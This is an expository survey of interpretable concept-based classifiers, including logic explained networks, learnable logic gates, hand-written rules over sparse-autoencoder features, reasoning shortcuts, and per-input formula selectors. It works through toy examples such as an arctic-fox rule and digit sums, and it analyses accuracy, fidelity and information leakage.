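### Extracting rules from a trained network

One way to get a rule is to train a small neural network on the concepts, then write a formula that reproduces its predictions. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) introduced a family of such models, called LENs. According to *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022), a LEN provides a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) for each class, which should be true exactly when the network predicts that class. The method rounds the concept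 activations to 0 or 1 and builds a truth table from the trained network's predictions.

Joining the explanations of single images with ∨ can give a rule for the whole class. In an example from Ciravegna and colleagues, a photograph of a person's face gives "nose ∧ lips" and one of a person from behind gives "feet ∧ hair ∧ ears", so the joined rule for "human" covers both views. Standard algorithms can then shorten the rule. For example, "(person ∧ nose) ∨ (¬person ∧ nose)" reduces to "nose", because the result is the same with or without "person".

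A full truth table is only practical for a few concepts, because each additional concept doubles the number of rows. LENs therefore include training terms that keep the network simple. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) uses an entropy-based criterion to pick out the most relevant concepts for each class, which produces shorter formulas. The researchers report higher accuracy than established readable models and similar accuracy to black-box networks.

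A short formula can reveal a problem in the training data. If the rule for "wolf" is "snow ∧ tree", the photographs of wolves probably came from snowy forests, and the model has learned to recognize the scenery. A list of important concepts would also contain "snow" and "tree", but it would not show that the two together are enough for the model to predict a wolf.

Sources disagree on whether the formula describes what the network computes. *PyTorch, Explain! A Python library for Logic Explained Networks* (2021) presents the formulas as descriptions of how the network combines concepts. Alessio Ragno objects in AIhub's *TELL* (2025) that LENs derive their formulas after training, so the formulas may not match the model's behavior.

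A small example supports the objection. Suppose a network computes e · (w + b − 2wb) and predicts "arctic fox" when the result is above 0.5. When each concept is either 0 or 1, the network agrees with the extracted fox rule in all eight cases. For an animal with e = 0.9, w = 0.6 and b = 0.45, the result is 0.9 × 0.51 = 0.459, so the network predicts "other animal". Rounding the activations gives pointed ears, white fur and no brown fur, so the rule predicts "arctic fox" and misdescribes the network's decision.

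Researchers measure such disagreements with fidelity, the share of inputs for which the formula and the network give the same answer. Even if fidelity is high on a test set, the formula may not explain a particular decision. A designer can avoid this problem by discarding the network and using the formula as the predictor. The explanation is then faithful to the predictor by construction, but the predictor loses the information in soft activations.

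Ragno's own solution, the Transparent Explainable Logic Layer (TELL), is a layer whose weights translate directly into rules. It computes a weighted sum of hard concepts with only positive weights and outputs yes if the sum plus a bias is above zero. With weights of 5, 2 and 2 and a bias of −2.5, the first concept is enough by itself, because 5 is more than 2.5. The second and third are enough only together, because 2 + 2 is more than 2.5 but 2 is not. The layer is therefore equivalent to x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃). To find all such combinations, the algorithm sorts the weights and searches for sets whose sum exceeds 2.5. Positive weights help the search because adding another concept can never turn a yes into a no.

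The translation is exact for hard inputs, but a single layer of this kind is a weighted sum with a cut-off, so it can't express the fox rule. A layer with 20 equal weights can still produce the 1,140 conjunctions from the previous example.

### Learning a decision tree

A tree needs no separate extraction step, because the learning algorithm produces the rule directly. The usual algorithm finds the check that best separates the classes in the training data, splits the data by that check and repeats this on each part. With soft activations, a check compares an activation with a threshold such as 0.5. The tree can check the same concept again with a different threshold, so it can pick out birds with bills of medium length.

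An algorithm that chooses one check at a time can miss the same relations that a linear head misses. Suppose all eight rows of the fox table are equally common. The algorithm first checks for pointed ears. The four kinds of animal without them are never foxes, and half of the four kinds with them are. Among the animals with pointed ears, neither colour helps by itself. For example, half of those with white fur are foxes, and so are half of those without it. An algorithm that stops when no single check improves the separation will therefore miss the rule. One that splits on either colour anyway can complete the tree by checking the other. Ciravegna and colleagues report that LENs can generalize better than decision trees on complex Boolean tasks.

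They also note that the decisions of readable models often change abruptly, which makes them sensitive to shifts in the data. In a tree, an activation that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 can send an image down a different branch, where the remaining checks concern other concepts. In a linear head, a small change to an activation changes the score only slightly.

Trees with many classes are also large. A tree needs at least 200 endpoints to distinguish CUB's 200 species. Seven yes-or-no checks can lead to at most 128 endpoints, so at least one path must contain eight or more checks. A person can easily follow eight checks, but understanding how the tree treats every species takes far longer.

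### Logic gates that can learn

*LogicCBMs*, by Vemuri and colleagues, places logic inside the model and trains it together with the encoder. Ordinary logic gates are hard to train this way because training a neural network depends on measuring how a small change in each parameter affects the error, and a gate whose output jumps between 0 and 1 doesn't provide that information.

The encoder is the same as in an ordinary CBM. It is followed by a layer of p logic neurons, and each neuron receives two concept activations, a and b. To choose the pairs, the model can learn a table with one row per neuron and one column per concept, then give each neuron the two concepts with the highest values in its row. It can also assign the pairs at random.

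Each neuron then computes 16 gates for its pair, one for each possible rule over two hard concepts. To make the gates work with soft activations, Vemuri and colleagues use fuzzy logic, which replaces each gate with a formula that gives the usual answers at 0 and 1 and varies smoothly between them:

| Gate | Formula | Value for a = 0.9, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| a AND b | ab | 0.18 |
| a OR b | a + b − ab | 0.92 |
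| a XOR b | a + b − 2ab | 0.74 |
| a AND NOT b | a − ab | 0.72 |
| a IMPLIES b | 1 − a + ab | 0.28 |

The remaining gates include each concept alone, the negations of these gates, and two constants that are always true or always false.

The neuron learns how much weight to give each gate. Its 16 weights g₁ to g₁₆ are at least zero and add up to 1, and its output is the largest weighted gate value:

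ẑ = max over i of g_i · z_i(a, b),

where z_i is the output of gate i. Finally, a linear head computes the class scores from the neurons' outputs. The training loss is the same as for a jointly trained CBM.

One logic layer is enough for the fox rule. The first neuron computes w XOR b, and the second passes on e unchanged. Their outputs add up to 2 for an arctic fox and at most 1 for any other animal, so a cut-off of 1.5 separates them. The effect of an intervention now depends on the other colour. Raising the activation for white fur by δ changes the XOR output by (1 − 2b) · δ, which is positive when b is below 0.5 and negative when b is above 0.5.

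However, a single layer of two-concept gates can't express parity over three concepts. Parity would require the four cases with an odd number of concepts present to score above the cut-off and the four with an even number to score at or below it, so the odd cases would need a higher total score. But the two totals are always equal, because each term depends on only two concepts, and each combination of those two appears in one odd case and one even case.

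Stacking logic layers removes this limit, because a second layer can combine the outputs of the first. But on CUB, accuracy fell from 81.55% with one logic layer to 77.62% with two and 58.76% with three. The deeper models also had fewer neurons per layer, 125 and 60 instead of 250, so depth may not be the only cause. Vemuri and colleagues say that such models need more careful tuning.

### Can a reader understand a sum of gates?

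Vemuri and colleagues used artificial data to test whether their method finds the right logic, because real images come without a known correct rule. In the two simplest tests, they trained the gates directly on truth tables. A model with one neuron recovered XOR over two concepts, and a two-layer model recovered parity over three. They compared their method with the Deep Concept Reasoner, which builds a rule for each input. The Reasoner also found XOR but had to write it as (c₁ ∧ ¬c₂) ∨ (¬c₁ ∧ c₂), because it only uses "and", "or" and "not".

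The third test used CLEVR-Logic, a set of computer-generated scenes containing spheres, cones, cubes and cylinders. Each class is defined by a rule, such as "a sphere or a cone, but not both". An encoder detected the shapes and passed them to two layers of 15 logic neurons each. LogicCBM recovered all three rules that Vemuri and colleagues list, with no classification errors, while the Deep Concept Reasoner made errors on 0.4% to 1.7% of inputs.

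These tests are much easier than reading the logic of a bird classifier. Two concepts form only one pair, so recovering XOR means choosing one gate out of 16. In CLEVR-Logic, the output of a logic neuron is the class, so no weighted sum follows. The CUB model connects 250 logic neurons to 200 species, so its final layer has 50,000 weights. A species' score can combine all 250 gates, with positive or negative weights.

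Random pairing makes the gates harder to interpret as discoveries about birds. Vemuri and colleagues found that it worked as well as learned pairing and adopted it because it is more efficient. CUB's 312 concepts form 48,516 pairs, and 250 neurons can cover only about 0.5% of them, so the model will probably never compare two given concepts, even if they have an important relation. Vemuri and colleagues suggest that the later layers adapt to whatever pairs they receive and that the logic layer has enough redundancy to learn suitable relations. That may explain the accuracy, but it also means the gates in the final model depend heavily on which pairs were available.

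The formulas for the gates reveal another difficulty. All 16 are combinations of the same four terms, namely a constant, a, b and ab. If each neuron settles on one gate, the whole predictor is a linear head with some products of two concepts added to its inputs, and there are several ways to write the same score. For example,

a XOR b = a + b − 2 · (a AND b) = 2 · (a OR b) − a − b.

Two models could compute identical scores even though one appears to rely on XOR and the other on OR. Correlated concepts cause a similar problem in a linear head, where different weights can give the same predictions.

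The same algebra affects how to interpret an experiment on the number of gates. Vemuri and colleagues cut the list from 16 gates to 8, keeping AND, OR, the single concepts, their negations and the constants. Accuracy on CUB fell from 81.13% to 63.32%, which they take as evidence that diverse gates matter. But as the equation shows, the final layer can still build XOR from the remaining gates, using up to three neurons. The smaller list may have lowered accuracy because building the missing gates used up the 250 neurons faster, or because training became harder.

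A neuron's name can also be misleading if its weights are spread over several gates. Suppose a neuron outputs the maximum of its weighted gates, with a weight of 0.6 on XOR and 0.4 on AND. It outputs 0.6 when exactly one concept is present. When both are present, XOR gives 0 but AND brings the output to 0.4. A reader who sees the label "XOR" would expect 0 in that case, but the neuron behaves more like a weak form of OR.

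Implications need careful reading. Vemuri and colleagues say their CUB model captures the fact that a ringed kingfisher has black upper parts if it has a spotted wing pattern. In logic, "spotted wings IMPLIES black upper parts" is also true of every bird without spotted wings. A high output from this gate is therefore weak evidence for a kingfisher, though many readers will think it is stronger.

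Before LogicCBMs existed, *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* (Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) described how fuzzy operators without adjustable parameters follow logic closely but fit data less well, while more flexible methods are often so loosely based on logic that their "rules" are hard to interpret. LogicCBMs uses fixed fuzzy formulas for its gates and gets its flexibility from the weights around them. Its decisions are therefore hard to read, even though each gate is easy to read on its own.

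There are also signs that the activations carry information beyond the named concepts. When Vemuri and colleagues trained the logic layer on CUB's true concept labels instead of images, it reached 64% accuracy, compared with 51% for a LEN and about 81% for their full model. A predictor with the true concepts should normally do better than one with an encoder's estimates. Noise in CUB's labels may explain part of the gap, and leakage may explain the rest. In another experiment, giving concept errors ten times as much weight during training cut the full model's accuracy from 81.55% to 47.16%. This is also consistent with leakage, though poor tuning could have a similar effect.

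### Long conjunctions are brittle

A conjunction fails if the encoder gets just one of its conditions wrong. Suppose a rule has 20 conditions, and the encoder detects each correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are correct is

0.96^20 ≈ 0.44.

The rule will therefore miss more than half of the birds that satisfy it, although the encoder is 96% accurate on every concept. A rule with five conditions would recognize 82% of the birds that satisfy it, and a rule that required the correct value for all 112 concepts in CUB would recognize only about 1%. Decision trees have the same weakness along each path. If a path has eight checks and each is 96% accurate, all eight are correct 72% of the time.

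Errors in real encoders aren't independent. A blurred photograph is likely to cause errors in several concepts at once, so the errors are concentrated in fewer images and more images have none. The true figure for 20 conditions would then be higher than 44%, but at most 96%.

Soft activations don't solve the problem. Fuzzy AND multiplies its inputs, so a conjunction of 20 concepts, each with an activation of 0.96, gets a value of 0.44. The conjunction can fall below 0.5 even when the encoder's activation for every concept is high and correct.

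A rule that requires only 17 of the 20 conditions is far more robust to errors. Under the same assumptions, it recognizes 99% of the birds that satisfy all 20, but it also accepts more birds of similar species. This rule is easy to write as a weighted sum, but its DNF is the list of 1,140 conjunctions from earlier. A designer who wants short, readable rules therefore usually has to accept more sensitivity to the encoder's mistakes.

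### Rules written by people

Sometimes people already know the rule and can write it by hand. *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle et al., 2025) applies hand-written rules to concepts found inside a language model. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and single numbers in that list rarely correspond to a recognizable idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a much longer set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features often correspond to ideas such as "bridge" or "red".

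The method first connects the features to named concepts. For each concept, the simplest version compares every feature's average activation in text with and without the concept and chooses the feature with the largest difference. A second version uses a weighted group of features, and a third trains a small decision tree on them. A threshold then determines whether each concept counts as present.

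The concepts that pass the threshold go to a logic engine. If the text activates "Bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA", the rule

Bridge ∧ San Francisco ∧ USA → Golden Gate Bridge

adds a new concept, even if no feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The engine keeps applying rules until they yield nothing new. The system can then push the language model towards the conclusion by adding the corresponding features to its internal numbers while it writes its answer.

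Helff and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of reasoning task. PrOntoQA uses invented words in statements such as "each lempus is a vumpus" and requires one, three or five steps of deduction. In Rail2Country, the task is to name the country whose flag matches the colours of a train's cars. A harder version replaces the colour names with comparisons such as "like a tomato". ProverQA contains logic problems in more natural language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two small models with ActivationReasoning (AR), one of those models without AR, and GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024.

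| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B with AR | Gemma 2 9B with AR | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 1 step | 51.0 | 95.0 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| PrOntoQA, 5 steps | 50.3 | 95.3 | 93.5 | 66.4 |
| Rail2Country, colour names | 41.0 | 74.7 | 93.7 | 82.7 |
| Rail2Country, comparisons | 29.7 | 62.7 | 86.0 | 69.0 |
| ProverQA, easy | 43.6 | 92.8 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
| ProverQA, hard | 36.8 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 46.4 |

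With AR, accuracy on PrOntoQA barely changes between one step and five, because the logic engine performs the deductions and doesn't make mistakes in long chains. The comparison isn't quite equal, because AR received the facts and rules of each problem in logical form, while the other models had to extract them from text. But when Helff and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned Llama the same rules in structured text, it still scored only 49.3% on one-step problems, so structured rules were not enough without an engine to apply them.

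Some methods without a logic engine did better on some tasks. When the instruction-trained Llama wrote out its reasoning four times and took the most common answer, it scored 91.3% on Rail2Country with colour names and 83.7% with comparisons, well above AR with the same base model. This method used about 11 million tokens (pieces of text), while AR used about 2,000.

The fourth task, BeaverTails, tests whether the system can recognize unsafe text in 14 categories. Its rules are very simple, such as "terrorism → unsafe", so the results mostly reflect how well the system detects the concepts. Helff and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on positive and negative examples, for which guessing gives 50%. The plain features scored 57.9%. AR scored 73.4% with one feature per concept, 79.2% with a group of up to five and 83.0% with decision trees up to five checks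 deep. On hate speech, however, the trees scored lower than groups of features, at 70.7% compared with 79.7%. Every version did poorly on misinformation, with a best result of 62.0%. Helff and colleagues attribute this to a lack of suitable features in the autoencoder, which rules can't compensate for.

Hand-written rules can also leave out part of what the system does. The published rules for Rail2Country include

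- blue ∧ white ∧ red → France
- red ∧ white ∧ blue → Netherlands.

The order of conditions in a conjunction makes no difference, so any train that matches the rule for France also matches the rule for the Netherlands. Yet Gemma with AR scored 100% on French trains and 95% on Dutch ones when the text named the colours. Information about the order of the cars must therefore affect the answer in some way that the printed rules don't show.

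### Correct answers from wrong concepts

In ActivationReasoning, the concepts come from labeled examples, and the rules operate only on the resulting concepts. Rules can also replace some of the labels. A designer fixes the rule in advance and trains the encoder only on the final answers, so the encoder has to learn concepts from which the rule produces the correct answers. Knab and colleagues describe this as a way to learn concepts when there is domain knowledge but no detailed annotation.

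The danger is a reasoning shortcut, in which the encoder learns concepts with the wrong meanings that still produce the right labels. Knab and colleagues point to work on this problem by Marconato and colleagues and by Bortolotti and colleagues, both from 2025. Arithmetic gives a simple example. Suppose a model sees pictures of two handwritten digits and has to predict their sum. Its concepts are the two digits, and its fixed rule is to add them. The training data contain the correct sums but no labels for individual digits, and they include only four pairs:

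| Digits in the pictures | Correct sum | Digits the encoder reports | Predicted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 3 and 2 | 5 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 6 |

This encoder labels every 1 as a 2, every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3. All four sums are still right, even though every digit is wrong. The addition rule is also correct, and an explanation such as "2 + 2 = 4" accurately describes what the predictor did. The mistake only shows when the model is given a new combination. For example, it labels a 1 and a 2 as 2 and 3, so it predicts 5 instead of 3.

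The errors cancel because each training pair combines a digit from {1, 2} with one from {3, 4}. The encoder can add t to its readings of the first group and subtract t from its readings of the second without changing any sum. If readings must lie between 0 and 9, t can be any integer from −1 to 3. Five encoders therefore fit the training data perfectly, but only the one with t = 0 reads the digits correctly.

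The fox rule has a similar weakness. If the encoder swaps white and brown fur, the rule still classifies every animal correctly, because XOR treats the two colours alike. The answer also stays the same if the encoder marks each colour as present when it is absent and absent when it is present.

One remedy is to add training examples that rule out the wrong meanings. If the data include a pair of 1s with the sum 2, the encoder must read 1 as 1, which forces t to be 0. Finding such an example is easy with four digits but much harder with a hundred concepts and a complicated rule. Training on a second task with the same concepts can also help, though it may remove some shortcuts and leave others. Suppose the model must also predict the product of the digits. For the pair 1 and 3, the readings 1 + t and 3 − t have a product of 3 both when t = 0 and when t = 2, where the encoder swaps the digits.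 The product of 1 and 4 rules out t = 2.

Labeling some of the concepts addresses the problem more directly. If the encoder treats all pictures of a digit alike, a single labeled 1 is enough in this example. A real encoder could treat that picture as an exception, so designers need more labels, and each one reduces the labeling work that the rule saves. Knab and colleagues describe a common approach in which people repeatedly inspect the model and correct its concepts or training data, but they consider systematic ways to prevent such failures still limited.

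## Predictors that choose a rule or formula for each input

Linear heads and fixed rules apply the same calculation to every input. In another family of predictors, the calculation changes from one input to the next. A neural network reads the photograph or text and supplies a short rule or a weighted sum, which the model then applies to the concept activations. In symbols,

t = s(x), y = t(c),

where s is the network and t is the formula it supplies for the input x. The label comes from applying t to the concepts c, so a person can repeat the last step by hand.

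The idea of choosing a formula for each input grew out of work on concept embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe a concept in more detail than a single activation. A predictor that works directly on embeddings can be very accurate, but nobody can read it, because a list such as 0.2, 2.5, …, −1.7 has no clear meaning, unlike an activation of 0.7 for "side effects". The newer designs produce the formula from the embeddings or the raw input, then evaluate it using only the activations. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, treat logical rules and weighted sums as two cases of this scheme.

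### Two formulas for the arctic fox

No single weighted sum can express the fox rule, but two can if a selector chooses between them. A selector is a network that reads the input and decides which formula applies. With e for pointed ears and b for brown fur, the formulas could be

- for white animals: e − b − 0.5
- for all other animals: e + b − 1.5.

The model predicts "arctic fox" if the score is above zero. A white animal with pointed ears scores 0.5 without brown fur and −0.5 with it. For a non-white animal with pointed ears, the scores are reversed. Animals without pointed ears always score below zero, so the model classifies all eight rows of the fox table correctly.

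White fur appears in neither formula, because the selector detects it directly from the photograph. If a person corrects the activation for white fur, the prediction therefore stays the same. Adding the concept w, white fur, to both formulas solves part of this problem:

- for white animals: e + w − b − 1.5
- for all other animals: e − w + b − 1.5.

Each formula now matches one of the two conjunctions in the fox rule, and a correction to w changes the score. But the selector can still choose the wrong formula. If it chooses the second formula for a white fox, the prediction is wrong even if a person then corrects every concept. The corrected values e = 1, w = 1 and b = 0 give a score of −1.5, so the model predicts "other animal", even though both formulas are sensible.

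Four published designs use this approach. Two generate a new formula for every input, and the other two choose from a fixed list. Barbiero and Ciravegna co-authored all four, so much of the evidence comparing the designs comes from overlapping groups of researchers.

### Generating a new formula for every input

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner, which builds a conjunctive rule for each input and class. Two small networks take each concept's embedding as input. The first outputs the concept's role φ, which is 1 if the rule requires the concept to be present and 0 if the rule requires it to be absent. The second outputs the concept's relevance ψ, which is 1 if the concept belongs in the rule and 0 if the rule ignores it. Both φ and ψ can also take values between 0 and 1.

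The model then evaluates the rule with a version of fuzzy logic in which "and" takes the smallest value and "or" the largest. For a concept with activation c,

ℓ = min(max(1 − φ, c), max(1 − c, φ)).

This equals c when the role is 1 and 1 − c when the role is 0. The class score is the smallest value of max(1 − ψ, ℓ) over all concepts. An irrelevant concept has a value of 1, so it can't lower the score. Here is an invented example for a fox in its brown coat:

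| Concept | Activation | Role | Relevance | Value in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| White fur | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Brown fur | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Long tail | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The rule is "pointed ears and brown fur and not white fur", and its score is 0.7. For a white fox, the networks could reverse the roles of the two colours. Taking the minimum of the conditions' values, unlike multiplying them, doesn't penalize a long rule whose conditions all have high values, but a single badly wrong concept still makes the score wrong.

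The relevance network keeps rules short by comparing each concept's relevance with the average, so if all concepts score equally, about half count as relevant. A user can change a setting to get longer or shorter rules.

*Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis*, by De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), applies the same idea to weighted sums. Their model, LICEM, classifies texts. One network turns each concept's embedding into a weight for every class, and another turns all the embeddings together into a bias for every class. The score of class k is

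s_k = Σ_j w_kj(x) · c_j + b_k(x).

This is the formula of a linear head, except that the weights and biases now depend on the input x.

One example in the LICEM paper is a drug review that mentions side effects but adds that most other medications cause them too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose "effective" has an activation of 0.9 and "side effects" 0.8. A linear head with fixed weights of 2 and −3 for "positive review" gives 1.8 − 2.4 = −0.6. LICEM can use the remark about other medications to reduce the second weight to −0.5, which gives 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4. The equation shows that side effects hardly counted in this case, but not why the network lowered the weight.

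A generated bias could decide the label without using any concept, so De Santis and colleagues penalize large biases during training. They also penalize non-zero weights. Both penalties are light, with coefficients of one millionth.

### Choosing from a learned rulebook

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, which keeps a fixed number of rules for each class. Each rule is a conjunction in which every concept is positive, negative or irrelevant. During training, the model learns both the rules, which then stay fixed, and a selector that assigns each rule a probability for the current input.

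A rulebook for the arctic fox could hold two rules, R₁ = e ∧ w ∧ ¬b and R₂ = e ∧ ¬w ∧ b. Write s₁ and s₂ for "the selector chose R₁" and "the selector chose R₂", exactly one of which is true. The whole predictor is then

y = (s₁ ∧ R₁) ∨ (s₂ ∧ R₂).

Many rulebooks could fit the same data. Debot and colleagues want rules that describe typical members of the class, so they add a training term that compares the chosen rule with the concepts present in each positive example. Each concept contributes a factor of 1 if its role in the rule matches the example, 0.5 if the rule ignores it and 0 if the rule contradicts it. For a white fox, R₁ gets 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, a rule requiring only pointed ears gets 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and R₂ gets 0. If one rule must cover both white and brown foxes, the rule requiring only pointed ears is the best one that avoids a zero for either.

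People can also edit the rulebook. In one experiment, a model had to add two handwritten digits using a rulebook too small to hold all the correct rules. Debot and colleagues added some correct rules by hand halfway through training. The selector learned to use them, and the rules the model was still learning then converged to correct ones too.

A fixed rulebook allows formal verification, which means proving that the predictor has a property for every possible combination of hard concepts. The checker tests whether the property holds for every rule the selector could choose. For example, both fox rules require pointed ears, so the predictor can never label an animal without pointed ears an arctic fox. On a collection of celebrity portraits, Debot and colleagues verified that a model never predicted wavy hair for a person with the concept "bald". *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning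 through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) uses the same technique for another model with a learned memory of rules.

### Mixing linear or symbolic formulas

Conjunctions are only one kind of formula that a selector could choose from. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, let the designer decide both the number of formulas, M, and the form they take. Their model is

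p(y, c | x) = p(c | x) · Σ_m p(m | x) · p(y | c, t_m), with m running from 1 to M.

The first factor, p(c | x), is the encoder. The second, p(m | x), is the selector, which gives the probability of choosing formula m. The last, p(y | c, t_m), is the prediction that formula t_m makes from the concepts. During training, the model uses all the formulas together. At test time, it samples one formula from the selector's probabilities and applies only that one.

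In the linear version, each t_m is a linear head with its own weights and biases. The model is an ordinary linear CBM when M = 1 and can express the fox rule when M = 2, as the earlier example showed.

De Santis and colleagues also ask how closely such mixtures can approximate other functions. They show that enough linear formulas can approximate any continuous function of the concepts as closely as desired. For a smooth function f of n concepts, each ranging from a to b, they divide the range into M equal regions with one formula each. With polynomials of degree k, the largest error is at most

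C · (b − a)^(k+1) / M^((k+1)/n) · ‖f^(k+1)‖,

where C is a constant and the last factor measures the size of the function's derivatives of order k + 1. For linear formulas, k is 1, so the last factor depends on how strongly the function curves. The error bound shrinks in proportion to M^(2/n).

This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of concepts grows. With linear formulas, halving the bound requires multiplying the number of formulas, M, by 2 for two concepts, by 32 for ten, and by about 7 × 10^16 for CUB's 112. De Santis and colleagues tested one to five formulas. Real tasks may need far fewer formulas than the bound suggests, but the theorem doesn't establish that five are enough.

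They also prove that a single formula can approximate any continuous function if it may contain addition, multiplication and one suitable non-linear function. This holds because a neural network is itself such a formula, though usually an extremely long one. Capacity is therefore easy to get, but the designer has to control the formula's length and operators to keep it readable.

The symbolic version does this with symbolic regression, a search for a mathematical expression that fits the data. The user first lists the operators that the formulas may contain, such as +, − and ×. Training then takes three steps:

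1. The encoder and selector learn together with M small neural networks, which stand in for the formulas. The selector thereby sorts the training examples into M groups.
2. For each group, an evolutionary algorithm looks for a formula that reproduces the predictions of that group's network. It starts with many candidate formulas, changes and recombines them, and favours those that are both accurate and short.
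3. The formulas replace the small networks. Further training adjusts their numbers, along with the encoder and selector, but leaves their structure alone.

In one test, the model had to predict a pendulum's horizontal position from an image, with its angle θ as one of the concepts. The correct formula is 8 · sin(θ) + 10. When the operator list included the sine, the search recovered this formula almost exactly. The linear version, which can only fit a straight line, learned roughly 2.36 · θ + 10.01 plus a tiny term for an irrelevant angle. A user who doesn't understand sines can remove them from the list and repeat the search with the same trained encoder and selector, though this somewhat reduces accuracy.

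A formula can be long even when the list of operators is short. For classification, De Santis and colleagues allow up to five parts per concept, counting every operator, number and concept in the expression. With 112 concepts, the formula for one class could have 560 parts. Searching for a formula is also slow when there are many concepts or operators.

### Reading one decision or the whole predictor

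All four designs can show the formula behind a single decision, but they differ in whether anyone can see the formulas the model might use on other inputs.

| Design | What the network supplies | Form of the formula | Can a reader list all formulas in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Concept Reasoner | a role and relevance for each concept | fuzzy conjunction | no |
| LICEM | weights and biases | weighted sum | no |
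| Concept-based Memory Reasoner | a choice from a rulebook | conjunction | yes |
| Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts | a choice from M formulas | weighted sum or symbolic expression | yes |

De Santis and colleagues illustrate the difference with the weight of the concept "brown underparts" for the crested auklet, a seabird. LICEM's weight varied continuously around zero from image to image. A mixture of two linear formulas had exactly two weights for the concept, and a reader could inspect both before using the model.

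Barbiero and colleagues offer a partial remedy for the Deep Concept Reasoner. They collect the rules it produces for the training examples, round them to ordinary true-or-false logic and join them with "or". This gives sensible formulas for the sum of two handwritten digits, such as "the first digit is 9 and the second is 8, or the first is 8 and the second is 9" for 17.

However, the joined formula differs from the predictor because it is true if any of the collected rules holds, while the predictor evaluates only the rule it generates for the current input. A new input may also get a rule that never appeared in training. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that these global formulas may not match the model's exact reasoning.

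A finite list also makes suspicious formulas easier to spot. Debot and colleagues prove that their design can reach the accuracy of an unrestricted neural network, whatever the concepts are. The proof needs only three rules: one that is always true, one that requires all concepts to be present, and one that requires all of them to be absent. To answer yes, the selector chooses the first rule. To answer no, it chooses the second if any concept is absent and the third otherwise. The concepts then have no influence on the answer, and the selector, in the paper's words, "simply becomes a proxy for y". A person who reads these three rules will see immediately that something is wrong. A model that generates new rules can do the same thing less visibly, by writing a plausible rule that is true for the input when its answer is yes and one that is false when its answer is no.

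### How much the selector can decide

Even a sensible list of formulas doesn't show why the selector chose one of them. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that their selector is a black box, which limits transparency about "when and why a particular expert is selected" (an "expert" is one of the M formulas). Barbiero lists mixtures of linear models among architectures that are interpretable by construction, but this description fits the formulas much better than the selector.

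In the fox rulebook, for example, suppose a white dog has pointed ears and no brown fur, so its concepts are identical to those of a white fox. The selector chooses R₁ for the fox, which is true, and R₂ for the dog, which is false. The model labels both animals correctly, but it gives the same reason, white fur and no brown fur, for classifying the fox as an arctic fox and for classifying the dog as something else. The selector distinguished them using something in the photographs that no concept describes.

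The two replies from Debot and colleagues don't fully answer this objection. The first is that training encourages rules that resemble typical positive examples, but R₁ and R₂ both do. The training term also doesn't apply to negative examples such as the dog, and the paper names the focus on positive explanations as a limitation. The second reply is that verified properties hold whichever rule the selector chooses. This is true and useful, since neither animal could be labelled an arctic fox without pointed ears, but it doesn't explain why the selector chose a particular rule from those it was allowed to use.

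A finite list does limit how much information can bypass the concepts. Once the concepts c are fixed, the prediction depends only on which of the M formulas the selector chooses. A choice among M options carries at most log₂ M bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Therefore

I(x; y | c) ≤ log₂ M,

where the left side is the information about the input that the prediction contains beyond the concepts. Two formulas allow 1 bit, four allow 2 bits and five allow about 2.3 bits.

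Sometimes the predictor needs this extra information. In another of De Santis and colleagues' tests, each image shows two digits with an operator between them, and the model has to add, subtract, multiply or divide accordingly. The concepts are only the two digits, so they don't identify the operation. A selector with four formulas can supply the missing 2 bits. The explanation is easy to follow because the chosen formula shows which operation the model used.

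The limit is more reassuring when there are more classes. Identifying one of 200 equally common bird species takes about 7.6 bits. With five formulas, the selector can provide at most 2.3 of them, so a model that makes no mistakes must get at least 5.3 bits from its concepts. But a yes-or-no label contains at most 1 bit, so two formulas are enough for the selector to determine the label by itself, as it did for the fox and the dog.

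Whether the limit of log₂ M bits holds also depends on how the model combines its formulas. It holds for the mixture of De Santis and colleagues because they apply one formula at test time and a single choice covers all classes. Debot and colleagues instead average the results of all their rules, weighted by the selector's probabilities. If one rule is true and the other false, the output equals the selector's probability for the true rule. That probability can be any number between 0 and 1, so it has no fixed limit in bits. If each class has its own selector, the selectors' combined choices can also carry far more than log₂ M bits.

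The limit also does not cover leakage through the concept activations themselves. In the mixture experiments, De Santis and colleagues reduced this leakage by training the formulas on true concept labels and rounding yes-or-no concepts to 0 or 1.

Generated weights have no comparable limit, because a weight can take any value and so can encode any amount of information about the input. Rules from the Deep Concept Reasoner are only slightly more restricted. Even after rounding, a rule can require, forbid or ignore each of K concepts, which gives 3^K possible rules. With 112 concepts, the choice of rule can carry about 178 bits.

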